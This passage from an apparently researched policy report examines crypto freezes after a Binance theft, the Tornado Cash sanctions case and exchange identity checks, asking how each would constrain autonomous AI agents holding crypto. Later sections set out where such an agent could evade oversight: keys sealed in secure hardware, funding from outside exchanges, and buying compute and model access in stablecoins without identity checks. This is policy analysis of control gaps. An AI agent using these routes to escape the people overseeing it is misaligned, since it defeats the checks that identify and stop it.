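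Small projects may keep such powers without their users giving them much thought. The team behind Beam, a blockchain for video games, used an old wallet with special rights to destroy about 984 million BEAM tokens, worth around $3 million, at the thieves' address. In all, committees and project teams blocked or destroyed about $33 million, roughly 1% of what the stablecoin issuers froze.

### What Binance has got back

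By 13 November Binance had used more than $6.34 billion of its own resources to replace its customers' stolen assets, so it is now the main claimant to the frozen money. The National found no comprehensive, publicly confirmed figure for how much Binance has recovered.

Returning frozen tokens requires a legal basis, not just the few signatures needed to freeze them. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) explains that some issuers and exchanges won't release frozen tokens without formal legal authorisation. They have good reason, because an issuer that pays the wrong claimant may have to pay again. In mid-November Binance obtained orders from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own legal system. The headline figure of $6.5 billion is the most that the order against the unknown thieves covers,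 and doesn't show how much was found. Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Grants Binance $6.5 Billion Worldwide Freezing Order* reports that the case involves 18 crypto companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, and that Binance doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing.

The same report says the US Justice Department announced on 12 November that it had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. Binance may therefore have to deal with more than one government before it gets everything back.

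On 1 December the Abu Dhabi court gave companies holding assets six weeks to hand them over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). A language model wrote that brief, so the terms need checking against the order. If the brief is right, the deadline falls in mid-January 2027, about 75 days after a freeze that took less than an hour. After the handover, Binance must still keep the assets separate while the courts decide who owns them.

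Tether isn't part of the Abu Dhabi case, and Binance is arranging a return with the company directly. Tether's running total of reissued tokens grew by only about 80 million USDT between early November and a later count, so by that count it could have returned only a small part of the 1.77 billion USDT it froze after the theft.

Transferring the ether on Arbitrum also requires a vote. Binance made the request on 5 November, and holders of Arbitrum's token are voting on it until 4 December. The votes in favour have already passed the required minimum. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, Binance expected the transfer about 18 days after the vote ends, which means late December at the earliest. A court order could delay it further. Binance has also agreed to cover the legal costs of the Security Council's members without limit, which suggests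 that the members see some risk of being sued for having moved someone's coins.

The thieves could still move the funds that nobody froze. They took about $628 million on Tron, and Tether froze 378.7 million USDT of it. They moved $242 million of the remaining $249 million within two days, according to an analyst cited by The Block. About $194 million of that left Tron.

The number of addresses that investigators have to follow grew quickly. The FBI's first list had 628 addresses, none of them on Tron. Elliptic had identified about 12,000 wallets by 3 November, and the Abu Dhabi order covers some 26,000. These counts were made under different rules, so they don't measure the thieves' activity precisely. Jonno Newman of TRM expects the assets to keep moving for months or years.

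### A theft that everyone was watching

An agent's wallet would not get this treatment. Binance's wallets were among the most closely watched in crypto, and a group of investigators was discussing the strange transfers while they were still happening. Three analytics firms traced the money overnight, and about 100 people joined Binance's emergency team. Nobody disputed for long that the transfers were theft, so the issuers ran little risk of freezing an innocent holder's coins.

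The size of the theft also slowed the thieves down. At $16 million a minute, converting all of the stolen stablecoins would have taken about three and a half hours, and their own buying raised the prices they paid. Someone with a few hundred dollars can convert it quickly without moving the price of ether. The 80% that issuers achieved here is therefore probably close to the best they can do against a holding in stablecoins.

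A smaller theft four days later fits this view but is weak evidence for it. Thieves emptied wallets at Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest crypto exchange, on at least ten blockchains in about 25 minutes. Researchers estimated the loss at $49 million, and stablecoin issuers froze about $10 million of it, or 20%, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* (2026). The lower share may only mean that the exchange kept fewer stablecoins in those wallets.

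Acting quickly is even harder when the police have to start the process. Lieutenant Colonel Thanatus Kangruambutr of the Royal Thai Police told The National what usually happens: "When we just finish writing the paperwork, the money is gone." After the Binance theft, issuers froze funds before the paperwork was done.

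## Sanctioning a mixer: Tornado Cash and the court ruling

The Binance thieves kept more than 420,000 ether because nobody could freeze most of it. Investigators could still follow the coins from address to address, and a firm that recognised them could refuse to accept them. Mixers break that trail, so governments have tried to stop people from using them. The US Treasury's most ambitious attempt was to sanction Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, in 2022. It lost in an appeals court in 2024 and took the mixer off its sanctions list in 2025.

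### How Tornado Cash works

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. It is a set of smart contracts, and its core is a group of pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size. For ether the sizes are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how the pool for 1 ether works:

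1. The depositor's software draws a random secret and computes a "commitment" from it, a string that gives nothing away about the secret.
2. The depositor sends exactly 1 ether to the pool along with the commitment, and the contract adds the commitment to a public list.
3. To withdraw, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the contract that the user knows the secret behind one of the unspent commitments, without revealing which one.
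4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to the address that the user has named, which can be new.

Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but the ledger doesn't show which deposit funded which withdrawal. If the pool has 1,000 deposits, an observer guessing at random has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right one, while the match is certain if there is only one deposit. The mixer therefore protects its users only while enough other people use it.

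A new address has no ether to pay the network fee, so many users go through a relayer, which submits the withdrawal and keeps a small part of the money. The relayer never controls the rest.

At first the developers could change the pool contracts, so depositors had to trust them not to rewrite the withdrawal rules and take the ether. They gave up this power in 2020. The appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), recounts that more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony", after which at least 20 of the contracts, including the pools, could no longer be altered or removed. Other parts, including a register of relayers, could still be changed. People who hold a token called TORN can vote on some of these parts through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

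### The designation of August 2022

On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. OFAC listed the website, 37 contracts and a donation address. Three months later it replaced this designation with a new one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an organisation run by its DAO. OFAC relied on two executive orders, one against malicious cyber activity and one against North Korea.

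OFAC's figure of $7 billion laundered is probably too high. US prosecutors later accused Storm of helping criminals hide just over $1 billion, and Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was linked to laundering. OFAC may have counted everything that passed through the pools.

*Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) explains that the listing barred "US persons" from any dealings with Tornado Cash's property, which in practice meant they couldn't use its pools. US persons are citizens and permanent residents, everyone inside the country, and US companies, including their foreign branches. The ban didn't generally apply to a user in Brazil or North Korea, although a foreign bank that knowingly provided significant services to the mixer risked losing its US accounts.

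Americans with ether in a pool could ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it, and they could still read and publish the code. A stablecoin issuer could freeze its own tokens in a sanctioned pool, but the contracts kept paying out ether to anyone with a valid proof.

### Why the appeals court ruled against the Treasury

Six users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), a federal district court in Texas sided with the Treasury, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

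The case depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the pool contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The Treasury needed to win all three points, but the appeals court ruled only on whether the contracts were property.

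The district court had deferred to OFAC's own definition of "property". US courts had long accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Willett therefore looked for the best reading of the law. He consulted dictionaries from around 1977 and concluded that property has to be capable of being owned, and that ownership normally includes a right to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools. The developers can't change them or switch them off, and North Korea's hackers could still withdraw their money after the listing.

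Willett also tested the pools against OFAC's definition, so his conclusion doesn't depend on *Loper Bright* alone. The definition includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". He pointed out that a person can own everything else on the list, from bank deposits to patents, and read those two phrases as also limited to things a person can own.

The Treasury argued that the pools made a standing offer to anyone who wanted to use them, and the district court had agreed, comparing them to a vending machine. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. A contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable pool has no one behind it to make or withdraw an offer. He also thought the pools weren't services, because a service involves human effort, and called them tools that people use in providing one.

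The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an author profits from a copyright. Willett replied that the pools themselves pay nobody. Some relayer fees go to TORN holders who lock up their tokens, but these fees pass through the register of relayers, which can be changed, and the Treasury had produced no evidence that any foreigner was collecting them.

### What OFAC can still sanction

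The ruling still lets OFAC sanction people by name, as the agency did with Semenov in August 2023. Lazarus also remains on the sanctions list, so an American who knowingly mixes coins for the group still breaks the law, whatever the pool's legal status.

As Levin and colleagues note, the court's reasoning depends on nobody controlling the contract, so it does not extend to contracts that somebody can change. Willett wrote that developers could disconnect a changeable contract to comply with sanctions. OFAC might therefore be able to sanction the register of relayers if it could show a foreign interest in it. The court also declined to decide whether a DAO is an "entity" that OFAC can list.

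The Fifth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The advocacy group Coin Center brought a similar challenge that reached the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama and could have ruled differently. That appeal ended in 2025 without a decision on the merits, after the Treasury had delisted the mixer.

### How well the reasoning holds up

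The legal blog inversecondemnation follows the court's reasoning and accepts its conclusion, but argues that lawyers' usual picture of property as a bundle of rights fits this sort of code badly.

The requirement of human effort is the weakest part of the opinion. Taken literally, it would mean that a fully automated translation website provides no service. This rarely matters, because such a website has an owner and is property anyway. But it suggests that the argument rests almost entirely on ownership and that the discussion of services adds little.

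A more serious objection is that the court considered the pools separately from the rest of Tornado Cash, which makes them look like ownerless code. Most people reached the pools through a website, and many withdrew through relayers who paid to be on the register. The people who built and ran those parts arguably offered a single mixing service that included the pools. Willett would answer that OFAC listed the pools themselves and has to justify each thing it lists. That is persuasive for the designation before him, but a narrower one aimed at the website and the register might have survived.

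The ruling also gives developers a reason to give up the keys to their contracts. A team that does so to reduce the risk of sanctions can no longer fix a bug or stop a thief. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation instead requires DAOs' contracts to be upgradable, which may bring them within OFAC's reach. Willett acknowledged such drawbacks but left them to Congress, which could add software to the statute.

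### The delisting and the final judgment

The appeals court sent the case back to the district court with instructions to rule for the users. Before the district court did so, OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury then argued that there was nothing left to decide.

The users still wanted a judgment, because an agency that voluntarily lifts a designation can impose it again. On 28 April 2025 the district court agreed, held that the designation had been unlawful, and permanently barred OFAC from enforcing it. The Treasury can still sanction another mixer, or other parts of this one, on different grounds.

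### Mixers that somebody runs

Three months before it listed Tornado Cash, OFAC had sanctioned Blender, a bitcoin mixer that Lazarus had used after robbing the game network Ronin. Blender was structured like an ordinary business, with operators who took customers' coins, kept a fee and sent back other coins. In November 2023 OFAC listed a similar service, Sinbad, and police forces from several countries seized its website. In January 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against three Russians accused of running both mixers.

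Neither case raises the difficulty in *Van Loon*, because the operators held their customers' coins and could refuse a deposit. Willett writes that in this kind of mixer someone "is always handling the Ether". Authorities had property to block, a website to seize and people to arrest. Taking the site down also stopped the mixing, which was never true of Tornado Cash. Police may still have to repeat the work, because operators can open a new site under a new name.

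### Prosecuting the developers

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, days after the designation. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges rejected the defence that he had only written software. They found that the mixer did what its makers had designed it to do, and that the makers could have built in safeguards against criminal money but hadn't. He appealed, and since February 2025 he has been allowed to prepare the appeal outside prison under electronic monitoring.

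The Fifth Circuit ruled that the Tornado Cash pools fell outside a sanctions law because no one controlled them. The Dutch judges treated that lack of control as the developers' own choice and held them responsible for it.

Storm was tried in New York in the summer of 2025 on three charges: conspiracy to launder money, conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and conspiracy to violate sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the jury convicted him of the unlicensed business charge in August and could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two.

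Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that she heard the arguments in April 2026 without ruling. His lawyers said that maintaining a lawful tool doesn't make someone an accomplice of the criminals who use it, and that convicting him would criminalise publishing software. The prosecutors replied that he had helped launderers and profited from it. Storm had by then been convicted on one count and was free on $2 million bail. Failla may have ruled or the retrial may have gone ahead by December 2026, so both are worth checking before relying on the case.

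The sanctions charge is closest to the *Van Loon* dispute, since prosecutors accuse Storm of keeping Tornado Cash going after OFAC had listed it. The appeals court's ruling doesn't automatically defeat that charge, because OFAC had listed Lazarus before the mixer, and a jury could find that Storm conspired to serve Lazarus even if listing the mixer was unlawful.

### The withdrawn rule on reporting mixer transactions

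The Treasury had also tried to make financial firms report on mixers. In October 2023 its financial crime unit, FinCEN, published *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023). The proposal relied on Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury declare a bank, a country or a type of transaction a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury had never applied the section to a type of transaction before.

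FinCEN's proposed mixing rule, since withdrawn, would have required banks, exchanges and other covered firms to report transactions that involved mixing with a foreign link, along with the customer's wallet addresses and IP address. The definition of a mixer included any "code, tool, or function" that helps with mixing, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* notes, so immutable contracts would have counted. Ownership of the contracts would not have mattered, because the duty to report fell on the firms. The definition of mixing also covered single-use wallets, so an AI agent that created a new address for each purchase, for ordinary reasons, could have triggered a report whenever it dealt with an exchange.

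FinCEN withdrew the proposal on 5 October 2026. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026) reports that the agency accepted complaints about the breadth of the definition and the burden on firms, but maintained that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations. In March the Treasury had already told Congress that it recommended no new restrictions on non-custodial mixers, whose operators never hold the coins, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule*. The proposal had never taken effect, so firms' existing duties, including reporting suspicious activity, are unchanged.

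### What the sanctions did to the mixer

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors, covers every deposit to and withdrawal from the ether pools between January 2020 and December 2023. It compares the weekly averages before and after the designation.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before | After | Change |
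|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The market value of TORN also fell by about 60% within days. Measured by value, the 100-ether pool lost the most, with deposits falling by about 16,300 ether a week.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of other events at the time. Crypto prices were falling through much of 2022, though the drop came too abruptly for falling prices to explain it. The mixer's main websites also went offline, some exchanges began blocking transfers linked to it, and Pertsev was in custody within days. Most of these events followed from the sanctions or from the same investigations, so the figures measure the whole crackdown. The legal ban by itself may have had a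 much smaller effect.

The amount of ether in the pools is harder to interpret. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered during 2023 after an initial rush to withdraw. In every pool except the one for 100 ether, the average was higher than before the sanctions. They take this as a sign that the mixer still worked as a privacy tool. But the earlier average is low partly because it includes 2020, when the pools were new and still filling up. Some of the remaining ether may also belong to Americans who never applied for a licence to withdraw it.

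Cristodaro and colleagues report a much worse decline. They followed the pools on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to 19 June 2025 and found that activity on all three fell by more than 90% within a month of the designation. They also report that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months, and that balances kept falling after the delisting.

Their own table of transactions doesn't fit this account well. It lists 201,751 deposits on Ethereum over the mixer's whole life, but they put the average before the sanctions at more than 3,800 a week, which would come to about half a million over two and a half years. The 3,800 figure is more likely a peak, and the New York Fed's average of 1,184 matches the total far better. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in the same table leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, most of it in the largest pool.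 Cristodaro and colleagues report that the pools held over 200,000 ether at their peak, so balances had either fallen by roughly a quarter from that level or fallen much further and then partly recovered.

The finding that use did not rebound after the delisting is more reliable, because it comes from comparing recent weeks with each other. Weekly transactions on Ethereum stayed in the low hundreds. But the data cover only the first three months, when Storm had not yet been tried and the final judgment was a few weeks old. People who had left because of the legal risk had reason to wait and may have come back since.

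When fewer people use a mixer, everyone who still uses it has less privacy, including criminals. So even where the sanctions failed to stop a withdrawal, they may have helped investigators.

### Block producers who left Tornado Cash out

Every deposit and withdrawal has to get into a block, so block producers could in principle shut the mixer down by leaving those transactions out. Since September 2022, most of Ethereum's validators have used ready-made blocks instead of assembling their own. A builder chooses the transactions, a relay passes the finished block on, and the validator whose turn it is, the proposer, accepts the best offer without seeing the transactions inside.

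Many relays promised to follow the sanctions, and *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that these relays at first handled more than 80% of the blocks produced through relays. All of them let some forbidden transactions through, though far fewer than the other relays did. *SoK* (2022), an earlier study of the same market, looked at four relays that claimed to comply and found that only Flashbots had kept listed addresses out completely until OFAC added new ones on 8 November 2022. Three weeks later, Flashbots was still passing on transactions involving one of the new addresses.

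Block builders changed their behaviour when the law seemed to become clearer. Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 large builders responsible for about 79% of blocks. Before August 2023, several of these builders regularly included Tornado Cash transactions. After the district court ruled for the Treasury that month, builders accounting for 89% of blocks stopped including them. Titan Builder, which produced about a tenth of blocks, then handled nearly all of the mixer's transactions in the large builders' blocks. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile.

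The delays were nonetheless short. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If a fraction *q* of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is

12 / (1 − *q*) seconds.

With *q* at 89%, the wait is just under two minutes. At 99% it is 20 minutes. The transaction is blocked entirely only when *q* reaches 100%. The 89% is probably an overestimate for the whole network, because small builders and validators who assemble their own blocks also included the mixer's transactions. An earlier study cited by Brownworth and colleagues measured delays of seconds. Exclusion by most of the industry therefore delayed the mixer's transactions but did not block them, because a few producers refused to take part.

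Proposers behaved more consistently than builders. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics post by two of the same economists, covers the ten largest proposers, who approved over half of all blocks. Some never approved a block with a Tornado Cash transaction, which shows that avoiding them was feasible. The two largest, with about 40% of blocks together, approved such blocks throughout.

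The economists attribute this to principle, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid proposers 15% to 23% less in fees. That inference is shaky because they compared blocks proposed at different moments, while a proposer chooses among the offers available at one moment. A block can pay less than the average and still be the best offer at the time. The two largest proposers may have believed in an open network, or they may have taken the highest bid every time without checking who built the block.

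These figures all predate the delisting, which removed the legal reason for leaving the mixer out.

### Software with neither owner nor operator

The sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash by changing what people did. Users stayed away, website hosts withdrew, and block builders decided which transactions to leave out. None of them could change what the contract accepts, so anyone who ignored US law or wasn't subject to it could still use the pools. These people made an average of 307 deposits a week in the 17 months after the designation.

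How sanctions affect an AI agent again depends on who holds its key. A wallet provider that screens transfers, as Coinbase and Circle do, would presumably refuse to sign a payment to a listed address. If the agent can sign by itself, a sanctions list affects its behaviour only if its developer has programmed it to check the list. Sanctions then deter the developer, who could face charges like Storm's, and the exchanges and other firms that might later refuse the coins.

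Agents could also be sanctioned, and Willett's test suggests how a court would treat one. An agent on an ordinary server is the property of whoever runs it. An agent sealed in secure hardware looks more like the Tornado Cash pools, because its developer may be unable to change it. But the host can still switch off the machine, as a vending machine's owner can unplug it, so a court following *Van Loon* would probably find that the agent can be owned. The coins it holds are property whether or not the agent is.

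IEEPA would still require a foreign country or foreign national to have an interest in the agent's coins. If someone proved that North Korean hackers launched the agent, OFAC could easily argue that such an interest exists. OFAC would struggle to show this if nobody knows who launched the agent, or if the developer is an American who has since abandoned it. A prosecutor could instead ask a court to seize the agent's stablecoins as the proceeds of a crime, which requires no foreign owner.

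## Identity checks at exchanges, on the way in and on the way out

Stablecoin issuers and sanctions officials can act only on an address that somebody has already connected with a person or a crime. Exchanges make many of those connections, because they know their customers' names and see which addresses the customers pay. An AI agent may depend on an exchange when it is first funded from somebody's account, and again if it needs to change crypto into dollars or euros. It may never deal with one in between.

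### What an exchange checks

A new customer gives the exchange a name, address and date of birth, and usually photos of an identity document and their own face. The exchange checks that the document looks genuine, that the face matches it and that the name isn't on a sanctions list. If the customer is a company, the exchange has to find out which people own or control it. US law treats most exchanges as money services businesses, which must register with FinCEN, verify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

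When the customer withdraws to an outside address, the exchange screens that address by checking its past payments for links to theft, sanctions or other crime. The exchange must also follow the "travel rule", which requires financial firms to pass on details of the sender and recipient with a payment. In the European Union, the sender's details include their name, account number and blockchain address, and either a home address with document and customer numbers or a date and place of birth. The recipient's details include their name and blockchain address. The exchange sends these details to the receiving exchange through a separate, secure channel, so none of them have to appear on the blockchain.

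A self-custodied wallet has no company behind it to receive these details, so the exchange collects them from its customer and keeps them in case the authorities ask.

For deposits, EU rules also require the exchange to verify the customer's details before it lets the customer use the money. If the sender's details are missing, the exchange must reject the transfer, return it, or ask for the details. An exchange has the most control when a customer makes a deposit, because it already holds the coins and the customer is waiting for them.

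### The thresholds

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standard against money laundering, and countries write their own laws to match it. FATF extended the travel rule to crypto in 2019. According to crypto-license-io's *Crypto Travel Rule*, a commercial guide, FATF's rule applies from 1,000 dollars or euros. The US rule dates from the 1990s and applies from $3,000. According to FinCEN's 2019 guidance, it covers crypto firms.

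| | When customer details must go with a crypto transfer | Extra duty for self-custodied wallets |
|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | From $1,000 or €1,000 | Collect details of both sides from the customer |
| United States | From $3,000 | None specific to these wallets |
| European Union | Any amount | Above €1,000, assess whether the customer controls the wallet |
| Switzerland | Any amount | Proof of ownership at any amount |

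The EU requires more identifying details with crypto transfers than with bank transfers. A bank that sends €5 to another EU country has to pass on little more than the two account numbers, while an exchange that sends €5 in crypto has to pass on the full set of details about the sender and recipient.

The €1,000 test for self-custodied wallets applies to both deposits and withdrawals. A customer can usually prove ownership by signing a message with the wallet's key or by sending an agreed small sum from it. *A Deep Dive into Self-Hosted Wallet Transaction Requirements under the EU TFR*, published by Notabene, which sells travel-rule software, explains that exchanges should combine methods if one isn't reliable enough alone. If the wallet belongs to someone else, the exchange can check what the customer said against other sources, such as blockchain analytics.

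This test works poorly for an AI agent's wallet. The agent can sign the message itself, so the signature shows only that the customer can obtain a signature, not that the customer decides how the wallet spends. If the key is sealed in secure hardware and the developer can't use it, the developer may have to say that they don't control the wallet. The exchange would then have to treat the wallet as a third party's and ask who owns it.

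From 10 July 2027, a broader EU regulation against money laundering will ban exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts or offering accounts that hide transactions, for example by using coins designed for that purpose. It doesn't apply to payments between two private people's wallets, as travel-rule specialist Hannah Zacharias told Crypto Valley Journal. That could change, because the European Commission must assess whether self-custodied wallets need additional measures, including possible restrictions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the travel-rule regulation. CryptoSlate (2026) gave the deadline for that assessment as 1 July 2026, so the Commission's conclusions are worth checking before relying on the current rules.

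Some countries go further. Singapore expects exchanges to take extra precautions with self-custodied wallets and suggests allowing transfers only to wallets the customer owns. Elsewhere, regulators have refused licences to platforms that allow any transfers to such wallets, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026).

### The US proposal of 2020

In December 2020 FinCEN proposed a much stricter rule for the United States. Banks and crypto firms would have had to report transactions above $10,000 with self-custodied wallets, including smaller payments that added up to that sum, according to FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021), a notice that extended the comment period. For payments above $3,000, they would also have had to collect the other party's name and physical address, which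 the consultancy K2 Integrity considered the most consequential part of the proposal.

The lawyer Ethan Ostroff recounts that the crypto industry called the rule unfeasible because software wallets don't collect their users' details. This objection is only partly convincing, because an exchange could have asked its own customer for the other party's name, much as EU exchanges now do, although it couldn't easily have verified the answer. A customer paying an AI agent with no known owner might have had no name to give, and the exchange would probably have refused the withdrawal.

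FinCEN seems to have withdrawn the proposal twice. CryptoSlate (2026) reports that the Treasury's regulatory agenda for 2024 listed it as withdrawn on 12 April of that year. Unchained's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Reporting Requirements for Unhosted Wallets* cites a Federal Register document of 16 August, and Ostroff gives 19 August. The Treasury probably made the decision in April, and the press noticed it when the agenda came out in August. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN withdrew the proposal again, together with its rule on mixers. The 2024 entry may have been only a planning note and the 2026 notice the formal withdrawal. No such rule is in force, so a US exchange has to decide for itself how much to ask about a customer's private wallet.

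### Screening an address's history

Exchanges buy most of their screening from analytics firms, which label addresses and measure how much money passed between them. A payment straight from a sanctioned address counts as direct exposure, and one that passed through other addresses first counts as indirect exposure.

FATF's report on stablecoins describes a case from Singapore that shows how much judgement this takes. A licensed payment company found that one outside wallet had sent $5.9 million in USDT to one of its wallets and $250,000 to another. The outside wallet had earlier received $200,000 from a wallet linked to terrorist financing, which could account for at most about 3% of what the company received. The company counted both of its wallets as exposed, and the USDT issuer had already blacklisted the outside wallet.

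An AI agent that sells services to strangers can't choose who pays it, so if one customer pays with stolen money, an exchange may later flag everything the agent deposits. An agent with a new address has no history to screen, which can be a problem or an advantage. FATF warns that criminals often create addresses and then abandon them, which makes it harder for the authorities to see whether a payment is linked to crime. Agents may also create new addresses for innocent reasons, so a missing history is weak evidence of whether an agent is honest.

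FATF also lists weaknesses in the tools. They have difficulty detecting sophisticated attempts to hide a trail, their results need trained staff to interpret them, and analytics firms label addresses so differently that their results are hard to compare. Two exchanges with different suppliers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same deposit.

Screening is more useful when an exchange combines it with what it knows about the customer. In a French case from early 2025, a customer sent small, regular sums of stablecoins to one outside wallet for no obvious commercial or personal reason. The analytics tool showed that the wallet was directly linked to addresses already involved in terrorist financing. The exchange reported the transfers to France's financial intelligence unit along with the customer's identity, which investigators couldn't have got from the blockchain.

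### Laws that few countries enforce

A strict exchange in one country does little if customers can go to a lax one in another. FATF (2026) reported in its July update that 91 of the 109 countries that answered its survey (83%) had passed a travel-rule law, up from 73% a year earlier. Part of that rise came from eight fewer countries answering, as the number with a law grew only from 85 to 91.

Of the 91 countries with a travel rule, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement step focused on it. That is 60%, though FATF's summary gives it as "almost half". Some of these countries passed their laws only recently, and others may be working with firms informally. Still, in most countries with the rule, an exchange that ignores it has so far faced little risk of enforcement.

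Licensing has a similar gap. In the same survey, 95 of 130 countries reported that they require crypto firms to have a licence or register, but only 76 had licensed or registered one. FATF's assessors, who don't rely on governments' self-reports, found the requirement satisfactory in 59 of 149 countries. Their figure may lag behind recent laws, but it is probably the better guide to what an exchange will face in practice.

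A thorough identity check at a large US exchange doesn't affect money that leaves through a badly supervised firm. According to FATF, for example, a Cambodian financial group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37 million stolen by North Korean government hackers. Its customers also included online fraudsters.

### The way in

An agent's first crypto usually comes from its owner, who probably bought it at an exchange. The withdrawal then leaves a record linking a verified person to the agent's address.

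This record doesn't stop the agent from spending, but it helps investigators identify who is behind the agent, and a single link may be enough. If an agent received 1% of its money from its developer's exchange account and 99% from customers, the 1% still identifies the developer. Investigators who treated every payer as a suspect would mostly find customers, so the order of the payments matters. A withdrawal that arrives at an empty wallet probably comes from someone who set it up, while a later one for $5 may come from a customer who bought something.

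The check on the way in doesn't apply if the agent's first money comes from a wallet that isn't at an exchange, for example as payment for work. FATF's standard places duties on companies that move or keep crypto for others, not on individuals, so nobody has to ask for a name when one self-custodied wallet pays another. An investigator can still trace where the payer got the money, but each step back leads to someone who knows less about the agent and may truthfully say they only bought a service.

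Nobody knows how much money moves directly between self-custodied wallets. FATF once tried to measure it, but the data from different firms disagreed too much for it to give a definitive figure. In this year's survey, 58 of the 66 countries that rated the risk of such transfers called it high. Those ratings are based more on the fact that no regulated firm is involved than on any agreed measurement.

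Identity checks on the way in are probably more useful as a control on AI agents now than they will be later. Few agents seem able to support themselves yet, so most agents that hold real money got it from someone, often through an exchange. If agents begin to support themselves, a growing share of their income will come from strangers, and fewer wallets will start with a payment that identifies the owner.

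### What an agent can buy without ordinary money

An exchange's power to stop an agent from cashing out matters only as far as the agent needs dollars or euros. A thief who wants to buy a house needs them, but an agent needs computing power, access to a language model and perhaps some data, and it can already pay for some of each in stablecoins.

At EigenCloud's prices, an agent with $1,000 could rent the smallest machine with secure hardware for 18 months without using an exchange, if it had another way to pay for its language model. Conway Research and sellers on x402 generally take stablecoins without requiring a human account.

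A cloud company that accepts USDC can still require a verified account, but the rules for exchanges don't oblige it to. FATF's definition of a regulated crypto firm covers businesses that exchange, transfer or look after crypto for other people. A company that sells server time and keeps the payment is an ordinary merchant, and merchants don't normally have to identify their customers.

Evidence on purchases outside these small markets is thin, and FATF says that data "remains limited" on the use of stablecoins to buy goods and services in general. The cases it documents are extreme. North Korean organisations have used USDT in sales of military equipment and of raw materials such as copper for munitions, and Iranian buyers have used crypto to obtain drone components. Drug traffickers pay foreign suppliers of chemicals with stablecoins. These cases show that sellers of expensive physical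 goods will sometimes accept crypto without using a regulated exchange, but not how often ordinary suppliers would.

An agent that wants more than computing power and data soon has to deal with landlords, shops, employees and tax offices, most of which expect a bank transfer or a card. An agent could hire someone who accepts stablecoins, but that person will usually want to change them into local currency, and the identity check then falls on the worker. Some payment cards draw on a crypto balance, but the issuer has to know who the cardholder is.

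Sellers of computing power could check their customers' identities themselves. An agent would have more trouble avoiding these checks than those at exchanges, because it needs computing power but may not need an exchange. The checks would also add costs for many small hosting companies and their customers, nearly all of whom are people and ordinary businesses. Like the travel rule, they would work poorly if only some countries required them.

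### The way out

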